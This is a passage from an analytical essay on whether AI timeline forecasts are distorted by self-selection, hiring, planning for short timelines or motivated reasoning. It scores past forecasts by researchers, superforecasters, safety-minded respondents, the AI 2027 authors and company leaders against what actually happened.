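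Groups with very different reasons to follow AI can still agree about the near future. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher, skilled forecaster and member of the public all expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and growth of 2.5% a year in the American economy. The samples were 69 economists, 52 industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026). Selection has evidently not made these groups disagree on every question. But people who expect AGI to transform the economy within a few years would normally forecast much faster growth, so the industry staff in this sample may not resemble the people Taylor accused.

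Self-selection also affects the outsiders in such comparisons. A skilled forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may go into safety work, leaving less worried forecasters to represent the profession. In the invented example, if the 31% with the earliest dates leave, the average among those who remain moves from 2050 to 2056. The gap between the two groups is then 20 years, six of which result from those forecasters leaving the comparison group.

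### The dispute over hiring at Epoch

Employers can preserve a belief by hiring people who share it or who have an attitude that often accompanies it. In 2025 three researchers left Epoch to found Mechanize. Epoch had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and some safety advocates were angry that its former staff would now speed up automation.

Leong, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that forecasting organisations needed to be more careful about whom they hired. Leong valued diverse views as protection against bias, but said this worked only if people who worried less about AI didn't use what they learned to "cash in on the AI boom". Leong also warned that Epoch would find it harder to get funding, which would give any similar organisation a reason to choose safer-looking staff.

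Another member, Yarrow Bouchard, answered that an organisation which hires only people committed to short timelines will just repeat its starting view in its forecasts. Leong denied having proposed that. Bouchard still saw no way for Epoch to welcome people who think AI is safe and also ensure that none of them later starts an AI company. David Mathers pointed out that Epoch could hire people who have long timelines but still don't want to speed AI up. But he agreed that avoiding an echo chamber conflicted with avoiding another Mechanize.

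Leong's preferred solution was to hire people with any forecast, provided they accepted norms against speeding up AI. Even this could change the mix of forecasts without anyone asking about timelines. Suppose 40 of 100 qualified applicants expect AGI within 15 years. If 30 of those 40 would accept the norms, but only 15 of the other 60 would, then two-thirds of the applicants who accept have short timelines, up from 40% of all qualified applicants.

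Hiring can preserve long timelines in the same way. According to *aog's shortform*, Epoch has its own intellectual scene, whose main ideas include long timelines and optimism about making AI safe. Mechanize's founders came from that scene, and at least one of them expected AGI to be 30 to 40 years away. People can evidently start an AI company without expecting AGI soon, although investors might be more interested in founders with short timelines.

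### Telling selection from motivated reasoning

An AI company could compare people's forecasts before and after joining by asking every applicant for their AI timeline, then continuing to ask both those it hired and those it rejected. Selection would produce a gap between the two groups' forecasts when they applied, while motivated reasoning would widen it once the new employees owned shares. Seeing unreleased systems could also widen the gap, so the company would need to compare employees with outside testers who see the same systems but own no shares.

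Nobody has published such a study, but a few individual records exist besides Shane Legg's. Two of Mechanize's founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, gave their forecasts on a podcast while they were at Epoch.

In that conversation, from early 2025, Erdil and Barnett described themselves as roughly the two extremes at Epoch. Barnett thought the world economy might start growing by 30% a year around 2045 or a little later. In December 2025, after co-founding Mechanize, he still gave about 2045. However, he may already have been planning the company when he recorded the podcast.

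Erdil's dates did get earlier, but this happened before he left. When he knew little about AI, he might have said that growth of 30% a year was 200 years away. In November 2023 he thought AI able to do any remote job was 40 years away, and by the time of the podcast he had cut this to 30 years. His main reason was that AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than he expected. This is consistent with him being persuaded by evidence, though he also worked among colleagues who expected AI sooner than he did.

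Surveying the same people over time shows whether a group's views are shifting because its members are changing their minds or because its membership is changing. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel of experts every month and plans to continue through 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that this may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. The panel also has an advantage over surveys of a company's current staff, such as Anthropic's, because panel members who leave an AI company can keep answering. If Anthropic's sceptics resign, its staff could appear equally confident every year even as many former employees lose confidence.

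AI Impacts' surveys suggest that selection had little to do with the biggest recent shift in researchers' forecasts, although they didn't survey a fixed group. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A whole field's membership can't change enough in 14 months to account for that. The second survey covered more conferences and journals, but researchers from the original two conferences gave almost the same dates as those from the added venues. Most of the shift probably came from researchers changing their minds after ChatGPT appeared, whether because of the evidence or the excitement around them.

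People who leave AI companies could provide another test. Selection predicts that they had longer timelines than their colleagues before they resigned, while motivated reasoning predicts that their timelines will lengthen after they sell their shares. The best-known people to leave, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, kept their short timelines, but both left mainly because they thought AI was dangerous. Companies could learn much more by asking everyone who resigns about their timelines and asking again two years later.

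### What a head count can tell an outsider

Self-selection makes a poll of people in the field nearly useless as evidence, even if everyone answers honestly. In the first invented example, everyone who joined expected AGI before 2038, compared with only 16% of the people who considered joining. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, compared surveying researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind about AGI with surveying philosophers of religion about God. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but that is weak evidence of what philosophers in general think, because believers are more likely to choose the subject.

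The problem also affects summaries of expert opinion. About 80% of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were of AGI researchers. AI Impacts concluded that combined forecasts from such sources were probably too early by decades, which assumes that the selected group is wrong rather than other forecasters.

But a self-selected group can still be right. The people who join early may have noticed something important first, as the few researchers who kept working on neural networks in the 1970s did. If AGI arrives in 2032, the joiners in the example will have been right on average, and everyone else's estimates will have been two decades too late. An outsider who learns that a group selected itself should therefore ignore its unanimity, but has no reason to move their own estimate later.

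How many people join can be more informative than what they say afterwards. If 16% of those who study the question decide to work on it in one decade and 40% do in the next, the evidence for short timelines has probably become more persuasive, though better pay could also explain the rise.

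## Planning for short timelines without believing in them

A researcher can spend years preparing for AGI by 2035 while thinking it will probably arrive after 2050. To an outsider, this researcher looks just like someone with short timelines. A critic may infer from the work that the researcher expects AGI soon, and look for the motive behind a belief the researcher doesn't hold.

### Why early work can be worth more

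The standard argument for planning this way comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If AGI comes early, people will have had less time to work on making it safe, so each extra year of research adds more. Researchers can also better predict what early AGI will be like, because AI built in three years will probably resemble today's more closely than AI built in 30.

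The first point depends on diminishing returns. Suppose nobody knows whether making AGI safe will take 100 researcher-years, 10,000 or a million. Each doubling of the total work then adds about the same chance of success, so the chance grows with the logarithm of the work. One more researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work people will have done by the time AGI arrives. That extra year helps only if the scenario happens, which gives, up to a constant:

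marginal value = probability of the scenario / total work done by then

The figures below are invented, and only the ratio between the two values matters.

| Scenario | Probability | Researcher-years done by then | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 15% | 1,000 | 0.00015 |
| Late AGI | 85% | 20,000 | 0.0000425 |

An extra year of work on the early scenario is worth about 3.5 times as much as one on the late scenario, even though the late scenario is nearly six times as likely. Work on the early scenario would remain more valuable unless the chance of early AGI fell below about 5%. But its advantage shrinks as more people work on it, and would disappear after about 2,500 more researcher-years if the total for the late scenario stayed the same.

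Cotton-Barratt did a similar calculation with his colleagues' estimates. He defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the following 50. Their median estimate was that AGI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later. They also expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total, and thought that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem as to the later one. Multiplying 0.22 by 10 and 1.5 gives 3.3, so work on the early problem came out about three times as valuable, even though they thought AGI was more likely to come later.

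The result was sensitive to the estimate of how much more work the later problem would receive, and individual estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. With the other medians unchanged, the lowest estimate makes early work less than half as valuable as late work, and the highest makes it ten times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work done today attracts more work in future, and found late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and tentatively concluded that the field should do more about early scenarios.

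### A 10% chance as a reason to act

Open Philanthropy used a small probability in this way when it made AI risk a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would agree, and highly confident that it would find a chance of at least 1%. Without this view, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the funder's focus areas, but a lower priority. He had seen no data or arguments that justified confidence about when transformative AI would arrive.

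People who put the chance at 12% and at 60% could both agree with "at least 10%". Buck Shlegeris later cited the statement in defence of Open Philanthropy. It could be evidence that the funder took early AI seriously, but not that its staff expected it.

A biased funder that needs only a 10% chance to plan for short timelines would gain little by raising its estimate from 20% to 50%, but it would have a reason to resist lowering it from 10% to 5%. Later research at Open Philanthropy produced estimates close to that threshold, with Tom Davidson giving 8% for AGI by 2036 and Ajeya Cotra giving 10% for transformative AI by 2031.

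Outsiders can't easily check whether the wish to fund AI work affected Karnofsky's figure. He based it largely on undocumented conversations, especially with three AI researchers who were close friends, and warned readers that they were not a representative sample.

### How effort can differ from probability

A post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, *Timelines to what?*, shows how far a sensible plan can differ from the forecast behind it. It starts from the views of Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who doubted Anthropic's forecast for early 2027. In the post's rough summary, he gives AI a 25% chance of fully automating AI research by September 2028, but thinks only about 15% of what matters in decisions about AI will be settled before 2029, because many important choices will come after that automation.

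The post then multiplies each period's share by "leverage", meaning how much difference one person's work can make to those decisions. It assumes that leverage is three times as high before 2029 as in the following eight years, and then falls to a third of its level in those eight years.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
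| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The post applies this to someone considering a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective in AI policy. If they assume transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the choice is a tie, because five years of work with the degree are worth seven without it. They should take the degree if they use the unweighted shares but start work immediately if they use the weighted ones, even though their forecast is the same in both cases.

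Someone who heard that this person was planning mostly around the years before 2029 could easily overestimate the probability that person gave to AGI by then. The weights are also very uncertain. The author adapted them from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits they may be "totally wrong".

Motivated reasoning could distort estimates of leverage more easily than forecasts of dates. A forecast of AGI by 2028 will eventually turn out right or wrong, but there will probably be no way to check whether a person's work mattered three times as much in 2028 as in 2032. A researcher who found near-term work more exciting, or easier to fund, could forecast the date honestly and still choose an estimate of leverage that favors that work.

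### The case for planning across more dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good work could do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world would otherwise go well, and its two authors think prospects are best in the 2035 scenario. Automation by 2027 would give institutions little time to stop a small group from seizing power, while automation as late as 2045 would make an authoritarian government more likely to lead AI development.

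They estimate that the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. If both dates were equally likely, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.5 points in 2027. They think experienced researchers who can start at once may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it takes years to build organisations that can spend large sums well. People who want to improve the world that follows a safe transition should tentatively plan for 2045.

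The two authors' estimates of the value of the 2027 future differ almost fivefold, at 0.21 and 0.044 on a scale where 1 is nearly the best possible future. Both rank 2035 first, but they say the order could have been different if they had done the exercise on another day. If they are right about money, planning is a better justification for a researcher to concentrate on early AGI than for a foundation to do so.

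Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that people should spread their estimates over a wide range of dates rather than have short or long timelines, because experts disagree too much to justify a narrow range. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. He gives it a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, which is about how long a book takes to have much effect. Writing another book would therefore keep 80% of its expected value, though he used to think there was no time for one.

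Ord thinks governments prepare too little for AI arriving early, and that safety specialists may prepare too little for it arriving late. One reader disagreed about the specialists, having seen almost no research on how to solve AI's non-technical problems if AGI came soon. Nobody seems to have measured how the field divides its effort. Delaney suggests doing so in *What timelines to act on*, and tentatively recommends that people plan around the date by which they think AGI has a 30% chance of arriving.

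These writers mostly disagree about four assumptions:

| Question | Answer that favours early scenarios | Answer that favours later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Does work done now lead to more work later? | Only a little | Yes, because money, staff and knowledge grow |
| What happens to early plans if AGI is late? | Most of the work is still useful | Some of it is wasted or harmful |
| How likely is catastrophe? | Unlikely unless AGI comes unusually soon | Very likely unless people get more time |
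| Who is planning? | Researchers and officials already in position | Students and funders |

The third row, from Delaney, is the least intuitive. People who are fairly optimistic about AI have a reason to concentrate on early scenarios, because they see most of the danger there. People who think disaster is nearly certain might concentrate on late scenarios, where they have a better chance of preventing it. Someone's focus on early AGI is therefore weak evidence of how pessimistic they are.

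The second row matters most if planning can change the date. Greenblatt thinks work aimed at short timelines usually carries over well to longer ones. A commenter on Ord's essay replied that Anthropic and others argue that careful people should get to the forefront because AGI could come soon, and that these companies then push the forefront forward. On that view, a company that prepares for early AGI by building it makes early AGI more likely.

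### How a plan can turn into a belief

Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that a large effort to prepare for early AI might look like confidence that AI was coming soon. If AI didn't arrive soon, the field would look silly and find it harder to get attention for the more likely scenarios in which AI came later. He thought people could guard against this.

If everyone in an organisation gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 but spends four days a week preparing for that possibility, a new employee will hear about 2030 in most meetings and may mistake that date for the group's forecast. A commenter on Ord's essay said they had often heard capable people treat the median as the whole estimate, which leaves out the uncertainty that justified the plan.

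Written plans reach more people. The LessWrong post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* assumes a median of 2027, states that it won't argue for that date, and then describes in detail how events might unfold. The author did have short timelines, but the post also draws on workshops with about 50 participants, and a reader can't tell how many of them shared the forecast and how many were just working through its consequences.

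Eli Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that working through a specific scenario in detail is valuable "even if a particular one is unlikely". Many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although the year in its title was earlier than its main authors' median forecasts at publication.

In the last step, people who act as if AGI were near would start to expect it. No study appears to have tested whether this happens to AI forecasters. The nearest evidence comes from *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022), which studied international debating competitions where organisers randomly assign debaters to sides. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of argument with opponents and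 when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

The debaters had begun to persuade themselves before the debates started, which suggests that preparing to argue for a claim can be enough to make people believe it. Planners don't have to argue that timelines are short, only ask what would help if they were. They are more likely to persuade themselves if they also have to sell the plan, as safety organisations do when they use urgency to raise money.

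Records from the Future of Humanity Institute may show such a drift. The median estimate that Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 implies about an 18% chance of AGI by 2035, assuming AGI arrives within 70 years. In the 2017 exercise that Ord described, six of the eight participants from the institute gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. Two years of planning for early AGI might have raised the estimates. So might DeepMind's AlphaGo, which surprised many experts in that period by defeating one of the world's best Go players. The two groups may also have had different members, and the 2015 group, unlike the 2017 one, had discussed the question before answering.

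### Asking for two numbers

A simple way to separate planning from belief is to ask people how likely they think AGI is to arrive by 2030 and what share of their effort goes to work that would matter mainly if it arrived by then.

Someone who answers 15% and 60% isn't contradicting themselves, but they are assuming that early work has much more leverage. If they divide their effort in proportion to probability times leverage, as in the Coefficient Giving post, the two answers reveal how much more:

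(0.60 / 0.40) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 8.5

They are treating work on the early scenario as 8.5 times as valuable, before accounting for how likely that scenario is. A critic can ask them to justify that figure separately from any argument about when AGI will come.

Many of the people whom critics accuse of motivated reasoning, including Demis Hassabis and the Anthropic employees who answered the company's survey, have said what they expect and when. Planning for short timelines can't explain those answers unless it has changed what these people believe. It is a better defence for people who have published only a scenario or a research agenda, and for people who gave a 10% chance that others repeated as a firm prediction.

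Organisations should ask for the probability before anyone discusses the plan, since the mock litigants who read the file before learning their side were less biased. They could also ask both questions every year and compare staff working on early scenarios with colleagues working on late ones. Both groups would see the same news, so if they started with similar forecasts, and managers rather than employees had chosen who worked on what, a growing gap between their probabilities would suggest that the work was changing their beliefs.

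## How accurate the accused groups' forecasts have been

If motives had biased forecasts towards short timelines, the people with those motives should have predicted more AI progress than occurred. Most forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet because their dates haven't arrived. But since 2021 several organisations have asked AI experts, safety-minded forecasters and outsiders to predict test scores, revenues and other outcomes that become known within a few years. Most of these people predicted too little progress, with company leaders the main exception.

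### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's summary, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and they had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

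The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH contains competition problems for school students, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages.

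| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, whose careers don't depend on AI, underestimated it more. On each question, the specialists gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. If the four questions are counted as one, the results are only about 2.5 times as likely on the specialists' view as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios together would give about 65, which overstates the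 evidence.

The specialists' advantage also disappears when the other subjects are included. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because the specialists overestimated progress in climate technology even more than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the specialists 600,000.

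Specialists may simply expect more change in their own field than generalists do. That made their forecasts look good in AI, where the change came, but not in climate technology, where it didn't. Anyone who defends AI experts by citing their forecasting scores on the MATH benchmark has to explain why the same tendency was a mistake in climate technology.

The institute also checked whether short-run accuracy was correlated with beliefs about long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Worried people should have scored worse than the rest if they had exaggerated, and better if they had more foresight. The test is imprecise, though, because the accuracy score covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI. A person could have exaggerated about AI and offset those errors with accurate forecasts on other questions.

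An earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had a similar result. He tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

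### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of published AI researchers are a useful comparison because most respondents are neither safety campaigners nor company leaders. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded two such surveys in which Katja Grace asked about the same 32 milestones in the same words.

Six milestones came earlier than the median date forecast by the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016, and six came later or had not arrived by then. Two others came in the median year, including AI writing a good high school history essay in 2023.

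The 2022 panel's forecasts were far too late. Nine milestones came earlier than its median forecasts, eight of them outside the researchers' 90% confidence intervals, and none came later. Some had already happened when the survey went out, including an AI's victory over poker champions in 2019, which the panel expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

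Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real model of AI progress. They may have picked a delay that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, and that would sound equally reasonable in any year. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, and its good score is weak evidence of whether researchers as a group tend to forecast too early or too late.

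The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow.

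| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem | Median about 2054 |
| 17 users of the forecasting site Metaculus | AI solves a Millennium problem without help and a journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |
| Experts on the LEAP panel, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps to | 60% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd | AI solves one | 7% by December 2027 |

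The LEAP figure comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The questions differ in wording, and Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is the strictest, but these differences cannot account for a date 28 years too late.

According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt has invested heavily in technology companies and Marcus is a well-known sceptic, so anyone judging them by their incentives alone would have had reason to distrust both.

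### A survey of people with short timelines

The best test of the safety community is a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that 421 people answered, most of whom it had found through posts on X and its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave such machines more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents were the kind of people Taylor had in mind, although they were mostly junior.

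The forecasters predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The reviewers therefore knew the people they were scoring, but most of the outcomes are public numbers.

| Measure | Score known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
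| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

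Five of the seven forecasts were too low, two of them only slightly. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected companies to keep quiet about their models' hacking skills. Revenue was nearly double the forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. But Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct starting figure and the faster growth rates respondents were using, the forecast would have been only $19.2 billion.

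The respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. People inclined to exaggerate the danger would be unlikely to give the lowest probability to weapons of mass destruction. Their clearest overestimate was of public concern, which they expected to be more than three times as common as it was. This could be wishful thinking, since campaigners may want to believe that the public will soon agree with them.

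The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath deserves less credit than it seems to, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score already beat the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement, with a year still to go. Later respondents gave much higher figures. Without the news about o3, this group would have predicted far too little progress in mathematics as well.

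Epoch AI compared the accuracy of respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with that of respondents who expected them later. The first group tended to forecast higher test scores, and if a wish for early AGI had inflated those forecasts, the group should have been less accurate. It was slightly less accurate, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The comparison can't detect a bias that both groups shared, and they may have shared one because all the respondents read the same newsletter or followed the same accounts.

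Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, so a forecaster can evidently misjudge a trend over decades and still predict the next year very well.

### The LEAP panel and Todd's scores

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. The panel is new, so few of its forecasts can be checked yet, but some of those were wrong.

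Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them. The jump was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, though the score still reached the median forecast for the end of 2030 within weeks.

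In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon for an 80% success rate, which stood at an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Anthropic had announced that model two weeks before the survey opened, so much of the progress panellists expected over eight months had already happened, but METR had not yet published its measurement.

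By then superforecasters, who had previously forecast slower progress than the experts on this question, expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The institute hasn't published separate scores for panellists who work at AI companies and those who don't. That comparison would be more useful for judging the charge of motivated reasoning than any of these medians, and LEAP's records should make it possible.

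Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and thinks it would have been sensible to assume that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

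Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. His 32% was higher than most panellists' forecasts but lower than the 40% that AI Digest's respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd has scored five of his formal forecasts so far. In three cases the outcome fell within his stated range, and in two progress was much faster than he predicted. His median forecast for revenue, $225 billion by the end of the year, may prove too high.

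Todd was judging his own forecasts, chose which questions to discuss, and has argued for short timelines for years, so he is not a neutral judge. He admits to bad forecasts, but "I was too slow" is easy to admit for someone whose main argument is that AI is moving fast. The FrontierMath and revenue numbers don't depend on his judgement, but his conclusion that the forecasts were "only a little" too optimistic does. Tripling a six-month forecast adds only a year, but if the same rule held for longer forecasts, which nobody has tested, Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years until AGI would become two to nine years.

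His scores also can't rule out bias. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence in August 2025 pointed to 20% on FrontierMath, and his attachment to short timelines raised his forecast to 32%. The bias would then have made his forecast more accurate. The underestimates do show that any such bias was smaller than the errors in the other direction.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a harder test than any survey because it described events month by month. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario for each numerical prediction. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so changes it expected within a year were taking about 18 months. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

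| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
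| China combines its AI projects under state direction | mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Leading company secure against criminal hackers and insiders | mid-2026 | Probably not |

The September 2026 revenue figures come from Todd. The scenario's largest numerical error was overestimating how prominent AI would become as a public issue, as AI Digest's respondents also did. Its authors now think they also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so the scenario's starting point was too advanced.

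The authors got the 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and they didn't want those to dominate the result. A plain average of the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%, so to their credit they chose the lowest figure. In August, however, they dropped old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, where the scenario's SWE-bench forecast had done badly. Some of the rise from 65% may therefore reflect the change in what they counted.

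The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used. AI was progressing at 66% of the pace shown on the graph the authors had published, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace implied by one of their model's central trajectories for the scenario. A reader who had seen only the graph in 2025 would reasonably judge the forecast by the 66% figure.

The AI 2027 scenario was too fast, as one would expect if motivated reasoning had shaped it. But it described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts, so even an unbiased scenario of this kind would be too fast more often than not. Eli Lifland's own median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

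The authors wrote in August that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose the numbers for the model behind their newer forecasts. They tried to prevent this by choosing the numbers before they saw the results, although Lifland had already seen the output of a simpler version.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made similar predictions in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks him wrong for expecting freely available models to fall far behind, since the best were only about three to six months behind the leading companies' models in mid-2026. It also finds that AI revenue was well below what he projected. His best-known prediction, that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, is still unresolved.

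### Company leaders' missed dates

The clearest overestimates come from the people with the most money at stake. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. Fortune's report, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), omitted the "might" in a picture caption, which stated that AI would be writing all code within a year.

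Six months later, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. In an interview that autumn, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked him to confirm this, he said it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic kept. The share was closer to 90% only if it included throwaway scripts that programmers run once.

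Redwood Research thought AI would take nine to 15 months to write 90% of the code, even at Anthropic alone, rather than the three to six Amodei had predicted. It was more troubled by his refusal to admit the miss than by the miss itself, and noted that he had an incentive both to seem right and to make progress look fast. "Writing 90% of the code" is also vague enough that a person could sincerely believe it came true, which makes it hard to tell strategic reporting from motivated reasoning here.

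Daring Fireball had saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it, but a full year later its *Claim Chowder* (2026) gave a kinder verdict, concluding that Amodei had been wrong mainly because his remarks were too simple. Anthropic's official expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 now looks likely to prove wrong as well.

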